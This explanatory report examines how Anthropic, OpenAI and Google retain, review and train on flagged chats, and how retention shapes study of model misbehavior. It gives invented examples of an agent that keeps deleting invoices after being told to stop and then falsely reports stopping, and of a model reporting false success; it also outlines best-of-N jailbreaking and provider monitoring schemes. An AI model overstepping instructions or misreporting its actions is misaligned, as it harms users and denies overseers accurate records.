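# Safety exceptions in AI providers' data retention and training opt-out policies, and the evidence of model misbehavior they preserve

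## What is a safety exception, and what does it change for a conversation?

Companies that offer AI chatbots store users' conversations and make promises about how they will handle them. They promise to erase deleted conversations after a set time, not to have staff ordinarily read conversations, and to let users opt out of having new conversations used for training, the process of adjusting a model on examples of text. A safety exception is a clause that lets the company depart from one of these promises for safety reasons. It usually applies once an automated system, a user or a reviewer flags a conversation because it may break the company's usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the product.

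Safety exceptions exist so that companies can enforce their rules. A company can hardly act against someone who uses its chatbot for fraud if that person can delete the evidence. A developer can also use the retained records, among other sources, to check how its own model has behaved, although they are an odd collection for that purpose.

### From prompt to deletion

When a user sends a prompt to a consumer product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the provider runs the model on its servers and saves the prompt and output to the chat history, which is the copy the user sees. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (copy of 21 June 2026), regular chats stay there until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them.

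A provider may keep a copy of a conversation outside the user's chat history. In the documentation for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model, OpenAI distinguishes "application state", the data a feature needs to work, from abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps to enforce its policies. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI generated them by default for all API use and stored them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law required it or where it was reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or a third party from harm. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI reserves the right to retain a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its help page on consumer data (copy of 2 December 2026).

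Along this path, the text may be examined by a safety classifier, a model that scores a prompt, an output or a whole session for likely policy violations. A high score can cause the text to be flagged, and a human may then review it. OpenAI says authorized staff and contractors may open consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve model performance.

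Separately, the provider may copy the chat into its training data if the user's settings allow it. Deleting the chat does not fully undo this. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (copy of 10 July 2026) says that Anthropic will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the chat remains part of training runs already in progress and models already trained.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their view immediately, and both companies commit to erasing it from their back-end systems within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for chats it must keep for security or legal reasons.

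### Keeping, reading and training

Mara, an invented user, has switched off model training in her settings. On 1 March she has a long conversation with a chatbot about a thriller she is writing, and a classifier flags one message, in which she asks how her villain would get past a bank's identity checks. She deletes the chat on 3 March. Under the ordinary rules, the provider should delete the text by 2 April, should let employees read it only for reasons unrelated to the flag, and should not train models on it. A safety exception can override any one of these rules without overriding the others.

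The permission to keep a conversation longer overrides the promise to delete it. Anthropic retains inputs and outputs for up to two years when its automated systems flag a chat or session as violating its usage policy. Mara's chat would disappear from her screen, but the back-end copy would remain. Anthropic refers to a flagged chat or session, not a flagged message, so it probably keeps the whole conversation, including the harmless pages of plot. That helps a reviewer, because only the rest of the conversation shows that the question was for a novel. Anthropic also reserves a broader right to retain chats "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy", without requiring a flag or setting a time limit.

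The permission to let staff read conversations overrides a promise of restricted access. Anthropic tells consumers that its employees cannot access their conversations by default, unless the user consents while giving feedback or a review is needed to enforce the usage policy. Only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may carry out such a review. Mara has not consented, but the flag can justify a review. At OpenAI, her opt-out would rule out only one of the four reasons for access, model improvement, which is the only one qualified by "unless you have opted out". Someone investigating abuse could still open the chat.

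Whether anyone reviews a chat is separate from how long the provider stores it. A reviewer could have opened Mara's chat on 2 March, before she deleted it. For some API customers, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires that review.

The permission to train goes furthest, because a model keeps what it has learned from a chat after the text is deleted. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, in a copy of 25 August 2026, lists four grounds, any of which allows the company to use consumer chats to improve its models: the user's permission, a flag for safety review, material the user submitted as feedback, and some other explicit opt-in, such as a tester program. Mara's refusal removes the first ground, but Anthropic can still train on her chats if they are flagged. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out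 consent model for personal data usage*, a memo for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, found the exception already in the privacy policy revision of 29 August 2025. With that revision, Anthropic began training on the chats of all users who did not object, where before it had used only the chats of users who had agreed.

It is less clear what kind of training Mara's chat could be used for. Anthropic's August 2026 wording ties the use of flagged chats to detecting violations and enforcing the policy, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". On a narrow reading, her chat could help train a classifier but not the next version of Claude. Anthropic has used looser wording elsewhere. An undated copy of its privacy policy on the tracking site ConductAtlas also includes the purpose to "advance AI safety research", and its model training notice simply lists flagged inputs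 and outputs among its sources of training data. The research purpose matters most here because it covers a study of the model's own conduct much more easily than policy enforcement does.

OpenAI's consumer help page has no equivalent provision. OpenAI states there that its use of conversations to improve models depends on the user's settings, but it doesn't specify whether training a safety classifier counts as improving a model.

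### Misuse by the user and misbehavior by the model

Providers build most of their flags to enforce usage policies, which bind customers. OpenAI describes its abuse-monitoring logs as necessary to enforce its policies and "mitigate harmful uses of AI". A flag therefore usually marks suspected misuse, meaning a user's attempt to get harmful help from a model. But a developer who studies its model wants to know how often the model misbehaves. A model misbehaves when it does something its developer did not intend, whatever the user wanted. For example, it might deceive the user, flatter them or exceed its instructions.

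OpenAI's announcement *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes two dangers. Bad actors may probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. An agent, which is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, may keep acting after the user has told it to stop.

User misuse and model misbehavior can occur separately or together, as three invented cases show. In the first, a person asks a chatbot to write an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords, and the model declines. A classifier may well flag this attempted misuse, but the model has done what its developer wanted. In the second, a person asks an agent to sort a folder of invoices, sees it deleting files and tells it to stop. The agent deletes the rest, then reports that it stopped at once. It has exceeded its instructions and given a false account of what it did, but a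 classifier that looks for harmful requests has nothing to find because the person's messages broke no rules. In the third, a person presents a request for working ransomware as part of a long role-play, and the model writes the code even though its developer trained it to refuse such requests. This case involves both misuse and misbehavior.

A store of flagged conversations will therefore contain many phishing requests and ransomware role-plays but few cases like the invoice folder. Providers could build flags for those cases too, and OpenAI seems to be moving somewhat in that direction, since one stated aim of its newly announced automated monitoring is to keep agents within their intended authority. Under that scheme, though, OpenAI's staff would see only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chose to share the conversation. That may be enough to stop an agent, but it gives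 researchers very little to study.

### When the law or a court requires storage

The law, rather than a provider's own safety policy, requires some records to be kept longer than usual. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider that has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), the U.S. Congress extended the period for which the provider must preserve the report's contents from 90 days to one year, and allowed it to keep them longer voluntarily to combat such exploitation. These requirements apply even under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider promises approved business customers not to store their prompts and outputs after processing. OpenAI scans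 the images that these customers submit and keeps any that its classifier flags as potential abuse material, so that a person can review them. It therefore stores some images before anyone has the knowledge that triggers the duty to report.

Courts can also suspend deletion. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright suit that The New York Times and other news organizations brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because of privacy laws (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) lists ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as covered, along with the API except for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were not covered. The duty ended as of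 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the output logs of accounts associated with a list of named web domains.

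According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge issued the order to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. If they did, a sample of the surviving chats would mislead the court. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that she refused to reconsider the order partly because it was too early to decide about such sampling bias. The preserved chats would also be useful for studying model behavior, because OpenAI kept months of conversations whether or not anything had flagged them. But Lightcap states that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations, which rules out using it for research.

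The parties were still arguing about logs in 2026. The news organizations asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs (Moreno, 9 July 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

### What is left by month four

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January, and in April an engineer notices that it sometimes reports success on tasks it could not finish. She needs conversations from January to find out whether this began with the release or with an update in February. If the retention window, the time for which the company stores prompts and outputs before deleting them, is 30 days, as it normally is for OpenAI's API logs, the company will have deleted all of January's conversations by early March, except any it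 had a special reason to keep.

Flags are one such reason, and the flags on January's conversations came from January's classifiers. Nobody can flag the false reports of success in April, because nobody was looking for them when the text still existed. Anthropic keeps its trust and safety classification scores for up to seven years, much longer than the text of the flagged chats, but these scores help only a little. Each one records a single classifier's result on a single question, and a new classifier can't be run without the text.

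Consumer chat histories last longer because they stay until the user deletes them. They are still an incomplete record of January, because some users have deleted their chats. The engineer cannot assume that the missing chats resembled the remaining ones, a doubt the court in New York shared. She is also not free to read every remaining chat. Under OpenAI's consumer rules, for instance, staff may open an opted-out user's chat to investigate abuse but not to improve the model.

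She can still learn something in other ways. If the company kept January's version of the model, she can run it on new test prompts, and if it reports false successes, the fault was already there. How often users encountered it depends on what they were asking for in January, which test prompts can only approximate. She can also start counting false successes in a sample of April's traffic, but that count won't cover earlier months. Keeping every conversation for longer would have let her answer the question directly, but the company would have had to decide on that before January, without knowing what she would later need to look for, and every user who deleted a conversation would have waited longer for the text to disappear.

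## What do the consumer policies say?

How many of the January chats the engineer could still read would depend on which company's chatbot she worked on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let consumers delete chats and keep new ones out of training, but they make different exceptions. Anthropic keeps a chat longer if its systems flag it, Google does so if a person has reviewed the chat, and OpenAI does so if the company has security or legal reasons. The companies differ most over whether they can train on a flagged chat when the user has opted out.

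Each company spreads its rules over several pages and revises them at different times. Anthropic gives its storage periods on a help page and its opt-out clause in its privacy policy. ConductAtlas has a copy of the version of that policy effective 8 July 2026. OpenAI explains training in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, and storage on its consumer help page. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers the Gemini chatbot, is dated 27 March 2026, and the attached questions and answers are dated 5 May.

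| Provider | Ordinary window | Window if flagged or reviewed | Staff access | Training after an opt-out | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged: up to 2 years; classifier scores: up to 7 years | None by default; exceptions for feedback with consent and for enforcing the usage policy | Yes, on flagged chats and feedback | Storage: copy of 10 July 2026; opt-out clause: effective 8 July 2026 |
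| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No fixed limit; longer for security or legal reasons | Abuse and security investigations, support, legal matters; model improvement unless the user has opted out | No exception for flagged chats | Training: 13 March 2026; storage and access: copy of 2 December 2026 |
| Google | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user has switched saving off | Reviewed by a person: up to 3 years | Review to improve services and to protect Google, users and the public; only protective review continues when saving is off | Yes, on feedback and the preceding 24 hours of chats; unclear for safety classifiers | 27 March and 5 May 2026 |

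### How long the text survives

Anthropic keeps some unflagged chats for longer than flagged ones. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of their chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, but only of chats the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. It also keeps feedback for five years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains that clicking the thumbs-down button under one answer stores the entire conversation as feedback.

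A click on the feedback button can be more useful than a safety flag to someone studying model misbehavior. If the person whose agent deleted the invoices complained this way, Anthropic could keep the whole exchange for five years, even though no classifier had flagged it. But the user has to notice the problem first, and one who believes the agent's report that it stopped immediately has no reason to complain.

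Anthropic used to delete consumers' prompts and outputs from its back end automatically within 90 days and keep feedback for ten years, according to *Data input controls and audit*, an older page without a date. It already kept flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. The two-year limit used to apply when classifiers flagged a prompt, but it now applies when automated systems flag a chat or session as violating the usage policy. A flag on a session can, at least in principle, be based on what an agent did over many steps as well as on what the user typed.

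Anthropic also keeps unflagged consumer chats for safety purposes. In June 2026, the company began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models, which affected business customers with zero data retention. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* exempts consumer plans from the change because Anthropic already retained their inputs and outputs for safety purposes.

OpenAI sets no maximum retention period for deleted chats it keeps for security or legal reasons, so users can't work out when those chats will be erased. Temporary chats have a 30-day limit, but it applies only while they stay temporary. If a user saves one, OpenAI treats it as a regular chat, subject to the account's training setting.

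Google uses a single setting, Keep Activity, to control both storage and training. When it is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default, and the user can change this to three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. When it is off, Google keeps new chats with the user's account for 72 hours. It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for Gemini's replies and says it keeps the rest partly in case of a system failure.

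Once a person has reviewed a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Removing this link gives users some protection from being identified, but it also prevents them from deleting the chat and prevents researchers from looking up what the same person asked the next day.

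Google doesn't say explicitly whether it can also keep reviewed chats for up to three years when Keep Activity is off. It promises to hold chats made with the setting off "with your account" for 72 hours, but it also allows people to review them for protective reasons. The three-year rule makes no exception for these chats, so Google could keep a copy disconnected from the account for longer than 72 hours without contradicting its promise.

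### What reviewers look for

Google has people read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and to suggest better ones. This review examines the model, so it differs in purpose from the review that Mara's flag would trigger at Anthropic. Google also reviews chats to enforce its terms of service, including its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which is closer to the purpose of a usage-policy flag.

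The reviewed chats that Google keeps for three years should therefore contain more evidence of ordinary bad answers than a collection of only suspected misuse. Google does not explain in the notice how it chooses these chats, so it is unclear how well they represent Gemini's behavior in general. The reviewers' findings would apply to all the traffic in the pool if Google drew the chats at random, but not if it picked ones that already looked suspicious.

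Users can stop Google from reviewing their future chats to improve its services by turning off Keep Activity. Google still uses those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Unless these users submit feedback, reviewers are therefore more likely to read their chats because of suspected abuse than because Gemini gave a poor answer. Google has specially trained teams review feedback regardless of the setting.

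Google offers Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that can operate a remote browser, only to users who have Keep Activity on. Connections to some other services, such as Google Workspace, also require the setting. Sessions in which Gemini Agent could exceed its instructions on a website therefore come only from users whose activity Google is saving. This is useful for investigating agents, but users who opt out lose access to these features.

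OpenAI monitors and logs each time authorized personnel open user content, and requires them to complete security and privacy training first. It may send selected portions of content to outside service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes". Annotators label text, for instance by marking whether an answer is harmful. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether annotators see flagged chats from users who have opted out of training.

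### Training after an opt-out

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman, Capstick and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), compared the privacy policies of six U.S. developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers coded each company's documents against a set of questions based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, which is why an opt-out matters. Some appeared to keep the data indefinitely, and the policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices. This method can show what a company discloses, but not how many chats it uses under each clause.

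OpenAI makes the plainest promise to users who opt out: "Once you opt out, new conversations will not be used to train our models." Neither the page with this promise nor OpenAI's consumer help page makes an exception for flagged chats, so neither allows OpenAI to train on Mara's flagged chat after she has opted out. On a strict reading, "our models" would include safety classifiers, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the promise covers them.

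OpenAI's promise also covers only new conversations, so a chat that Mara held before she changed the setting would remain available for training. Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change the settings of Sora, OpenAI's video product, but an opt-out through the company's privacy portal covers both. Anthropic, by contrast, stops using both previous and new chats for future training when a user opts out, apart from the exceptions it reserves, which include flagged chats.

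Google also tells users that it will not train its AI models on future chats once Keep Activity is off, unless they send feedback. If they do, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, along with uploaded files and material from connected apps, and may use all of it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Anthropic collects one conversation when a user sends feedback.

Two other passages in Google's notice complicate the promise. Google says the activity settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. In a passage for users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, it lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protecting people from harm. Protective uses continue when saving is off. Google may therefore count updating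 a classifier as protection, not as the AI model training it has promised to avoid. It doesn't say so directly, and the passage on legal bases doesn't mention the Keep Activity setting.

Only Anthropic openly reserves the right to train on flagged chats after an opt-out. The data it uses for model improvement can include the entire conversation, the user's custom styles and preferences, and information collected through Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat.

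That exclusion protects users' files, but it could make an agent's mistakes hard to study. If an agent reads a contract on Google Drive and misstates its terms, the training record could contain the false summary but not the contract needed to check it.

### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic's safety exception is older than the training opt-out it now overrides. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), effective 3 February 2024, the company promised not to train on users' non-public material except for feedback and material flagged for trust and safety review. It could use the flagged material to improve how it detected policy violations and enforced its policies, including by training models for its trust and safety team. Users had nothing to opt out of at the time, because Anthropic did not train on other private chats without permission.

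Anthropic described the exception to journalists in narrow terms. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024), the company said it could use flagged prompts and responses to improve its abuse detection systems, "though not the models themselves".

Anthropic's own documents were less consistent. An undated version of its *Privacy Policy* from the opt-in period contains the same narrow exception. But in a later passage, Anthropic says it separates flagged content from the user's ID and trains both its safety classifiers and "internal generative models" on it. Generative models produce text, as Claude does, but Anthropic did not define the term and may have meant a tool for its own staff, such as a model that writes abusive prompts for testing a classifier. It also reserved the right to re-identify the content to act against the user.

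The default changed with the August 2025 revision. Wheeler gives the revision's effective date as 25 September, but Anthropic's own log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, gives 28 September, later postponed to 8 October. The log's summary of the revision covers the new training choice and the five-year storage period but does not mention any change to the exception for flagged chats.

In the version effective 12 January 2026, which ConductAtlas has also copied, the exception includes a new purpose, to "advance AI safety research". Anthropic described the January revision as two minor updates that added a link to a health data policy and rearranged regional notices. It also called the October revision minor. Anthropic therefore most probably added the research purpose when it switched to training by default in 2025, while users' attention was on the switch.

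In July 2026 Anthropic left the exception unchanged but revised some of the surrounding text. It broadened its general research purpose to include "AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI", and added that it may publish aggregated, de-identified or anonymized findings, including from AI safety research. It also updated its description of outputs to cover actions outside the product, such as sending messages or modifying files. This last change is significant for anyone studying agents, because the policy's definition of the record now includes the model's actions as well as its text.

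The wording may have changed again since then. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes a 9 July edit as purely editorial, but lists another change on 12 September that added 11 sentences and modified two.

### What the present wording permits

The research purpose makes it easier to justify training on flagged chats. Suppose a team at Anthropic wants to train an experimental model on these chats to study why Claude flatters people. Under the 2024 terms, the team would have had to explain how this helped detect customers' violations of the usage policy or enforce that policy. Under the present terms, it would only need to call the project safety research, and it could use the chats of users who had opted out on the same ground.

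Anthropic also changed the structure of the sentence. In 2024 it said that it "may use or analyze" flagged material for stated purposes, which clearly limited the use. It now says that it "will use" chats for model improvement when they are "flagged for safety review", and lists the purposes after the word "review". A reader could take these purposes as limits on the training or as a description of what safety reviews are for. If they only describe the reviews, the sentence would not prevent Anthropic from using Mara's chat to improve Claude's prose style.

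Other Anthropic documents differ from one another. Its help page still had the narrow wording about enforcement on 16 March 2026, two months after the broader policy took effect, and again in August. ConductAtlas quotes an undated clause from Anthropic's consumer terms that gives "model training" as the use and includes advancing "our safety research" among the purposes.

In its model training notice, Anthropic goes further and states that it may use personal information from any of its sources, which include flagged chats, for purposes including pre-training, later refinement and research. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns of language, and the later refinement makes it helpful and safe. The research examines how models behave, such as what makes harmful or inaccurate responses more likely. Anthropic may also reuse the same material for newer models. This passage covers public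 web pages and purchased datasets as well, so it doesn't prove that flagged chats are used at every stage, but it allows Anthropic to use them that way.

The notice also contains the clearest link between storage and the study of misbehavior. When Anthropic decides how long to keep training data, it considers how long it needs the data "to investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". Tracing an old fault could therefore justify keeping the data longer. But this criterion covers only material already in the training data, so it would not stop Anthropic from deleting an ordinary chat outside that data.

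The permissions to keep a chat and to train on it also depend on different flags. Anthropic's two-year retention limit applies to chats flagged as violating its usage policy, but it can train on any chat flagged for safety review, which it does not define. It could therefore send a chat to review because Claude lied, even if the user did nothing wrong, and then train on it. If the user deleted that chat, the two-year rule would not obviously apply, but Anthropic might keep a de-identified copy, since it reserves the right to hold such data longer for research or statistical purposes.

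Anthropic also does not define safety research or explain whether a chat stays available for training after a reviewer decides that the flag was a mistake. It does not specify how long an opted-out user's flagged chat may remain in the training data. The five-year limit applies to users who allowed training, and the two-year limit applies to flagged inputs and outputs in general. It is unclear whether flagged incognito chats can be used to train safety classifiers. Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, but a safety classifier is a different model, and Anthropic does not mention flags in that promise.

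### A choice that depends on a hidden decision

Critics object that under such a clause, a user's opt-out covers only the conversations the company does not flag. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Override* rates the provision high severity and warns that opting out does not give users a full guarantee. The company writes the rules for flagging, runs the classifiers and benefits from the additional data.

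This exception differs from an ordinary one because Mara can't tell when it applies to her. Her settings show that training is off, but not that a classifier has marked her question about a bank's identity checks, and the clause does not require Anthropic to tell her. Unless she knows, she can't point out that the villain is fictional or decide to write the rest of the thriller elsewhere. Even a cautious user cannot reliably avoid the exception, because it depends on how a system she can't inspect will score her words.

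When it announced the 2025 change, Anthropic argued that training on users' chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. A novelist might benefit from a classifier trained on other novelists' wrongly flagged chats. But Anthropic was asking users to allow training voluntarily, so this argument does not by itself explain why the company should override a user's refusal.

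A better defense is that people who intend to misuse a chatbot have good reason to opt out of training. If opting out also protected flagged chats, the safety team would lose many of the examples its classifiers most need. Google makes a related distinction by continuing to use chats to protect the public after a user has turned saving off. This defense works well for keeping evidence, investigating it and training classifiers. It is much weaker for general model improvement, because the developer could learn from the chats of people who agreed to training.

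Anthropic's older policy also promised to separate flagged content from the user's ID before training. Depending on where they live, users may have a legal right to object to Anthropic processing their data. If they object, Anthropic must stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds. Someone like Mara could try this, but she would have no way to confirm the use she was objecting to. Anthropic also warns that requests about its training data are complex to carry out.

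The objection is strongest against how Anthropic describes the choice. Its August 2025 announcement told users that they would always control the setting and decide whether the company could train on their data. Its summary of the July 2026 revision again told them that they could control whether their conversations were used to improve its models. Both statements are true of unflagged chats that the user has not submitted as feedback, but Anthropic decides whether the setting applies to flagged chats. Anthropic could reduce the problem while keeping the exception by telling users after a review that it had trained on a chat, or by publishing how many chats from opted-out accounts it trained on each year. Notifying someone during a fraud investigation might warn the fraudster, but publishing a yearly total would carry little such risk.

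## What happens when a business customer has been promised zero retention?

Mara had to accept the consumer terms, but a bank that wants to use the same model on its loan files can negotiate. Many regulated firms have wanted zero data retention (ZDR), which removes most of what a safety exception would preserve. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had a substitute in which software examines stored conversations that the provider's employees cannot open.

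### Ordinary business terms

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business data by default. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. Anthropic said on 1 September 2026, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. The safety exceptions in business terms therefore mostly concern how long the provider keeps text and who may read it.

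OpenAI's business customers can apply for one of two arrangements that keep their prompts and responses out of its 30-day abuse-monitoring logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, product features can still store the data they need to work. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's two main text interfaces also ignore any instruction from the customer's software to save a response. OpenAI has to approve each customer for either arrangement, and the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

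Some text is kept even under ZDR. For example, OpenAI's interface for agents isn't eligible for ZDR, so the company may store the data an agent's session needs until the customer deletes it. This data could be a detailed record of the agent's conduct, but OpenAI keeps it to run the feature, not to study the model.

Anthropic deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days, according to a copy of its *How long do you store my organization's data?* from shortly before the June change. Flagged chats and their classification scores have the same two-year and seven-year limits as consumers' chats. Anthropic may also anonymize an organization's data for research and keep it longer, but only if the contract permits, so a business customer can rule out this use in its contract, which Mara could not do.

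### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners and makes Fable generally available, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines their category as models that are much more capable than earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused.

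The rule applied on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A customer with ZDR had to turn on retention wherever it wanted to use the new models, though it could keep ZDR for older ones. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained text stayed in the cloud provider's environment.

Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that a classifier cannot recognize from a single request. The earlier copy of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, 400 of them would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. The whole series would be hard to mistake for ordinary use, even though each prompt might look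 like an odd but isolated request. Anthropic also named state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which may also be spread over many requests.

By default, no employee could read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and every access was recorded in a log they could not alter. Anthropic described the exception to deletion in two ways. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later copy of the same page, says Anthropic may keep text beyond 30 days if automated systems have flagged it. Anthropic's list of covered models refers instead to text "subject to a safety investigation". Software alone can flag text, whereas an investigation suggests that someone has decided to look into the case.

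Anthropic said it was keeping the text to support its "safety work", a term broad enough to include studying how Claude behaves. But the attacks it listed were all attempts by people to misuse the model. The company added "autonomous misbehavior" as a reason for concern about these models only in September.

### Customers object

Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz's November Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

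CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This probably overstates the law, since the GDPR sets conditions for a supplier storing personal data but does not forbid it. Anthropic describes its customers' concerns more specifically, saying that a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing.

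Customers also objected to who would read their data. A law firm's files may contain privileged communications, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain people are allowed to see. Both kinds of firm already have staff cleared to read this material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concludes that customers did not object to review itself, only to who would do it. Most of the evidence comes from the more than 100 customers that helped Anthropic design its replacement system. They included every U.S. bank that regulators class as globally important, so they represent large regulated firms much better than small ones.

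The objections did not refute Anthropic's security argument. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the advisory firm Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior that unfolds over time unless it remembers something. That is a reason to store text somewhere, but not necessarily at Anthropic or for any particular period. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days.

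On 19 August, OpenAI took the opportunity to preview a system called Private Safety Processing. It told customers that it had designed the system to let it keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), and said that some other recent models had come with a requirement to let the provider retain sensitive content. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September.

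Until that was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR for their own internal business applications. It later included Fable 5.2, which it had added to the covered models on 9 November. For these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June. Its real-time classifiers still checked their traffic, and it reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement if someone misused it. Anthropic evidently considered the remaining risk from this selected group acceptable for some months.

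### How Private Safety Processing works

An accounting firm with ZDR uses an agent, built on an OpenAI model, to sort its clients' invoices. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's existing safety systems still check each exchange separately, but the text also goes into storage that the firm controls. Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together, such as all the steps of one long task.

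If these systems identify a risk, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The firm can investigate using its own records. It can also send OpenAI some of the text to appeal a decision or show that the activity was legitimate.

OpenAI also described a version for customers who would rather not run the storage themselves. OpenAI stores the text on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI staff have no copy of. The monitoring software still has to process unencrypted text, so this protection depends on what happens inside the machine while the software runs.

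*Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, names two techniques for this. Confidential computing processes data in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which software is running there. Tetali argues that such methods offer stronger guarantees than a written policy because others can audit them. He also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates matter for the study of misbehavior because OpenAI may find it harder to add a check for a newly discovered fault if customers' trust in a monitor depends on having verified its exact software.

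Gogia considers verification the difficult part, since security teams have long worked with indirect signals. OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper and begin the rollout in September. Its API documentation from late 2026 lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as a mode for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements, and refers readers to the white paper for a related mode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI doesn't offer the system to consumers, so nothing changes for ChatGPT users on personal plans.

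In August, OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reported only that OpenAI invites customers to investigate and appeal, which leaves much of the work to them. An OpenAI employee who could read the exchange might dismiss a mistaken alert in a minute, but one who sees only its category and severity has to wait for the customer to explain it.

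OpenAI is also testing private inference, according to Metz, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Any safety check would then have to run inside the same protected environment or on the customer's side.

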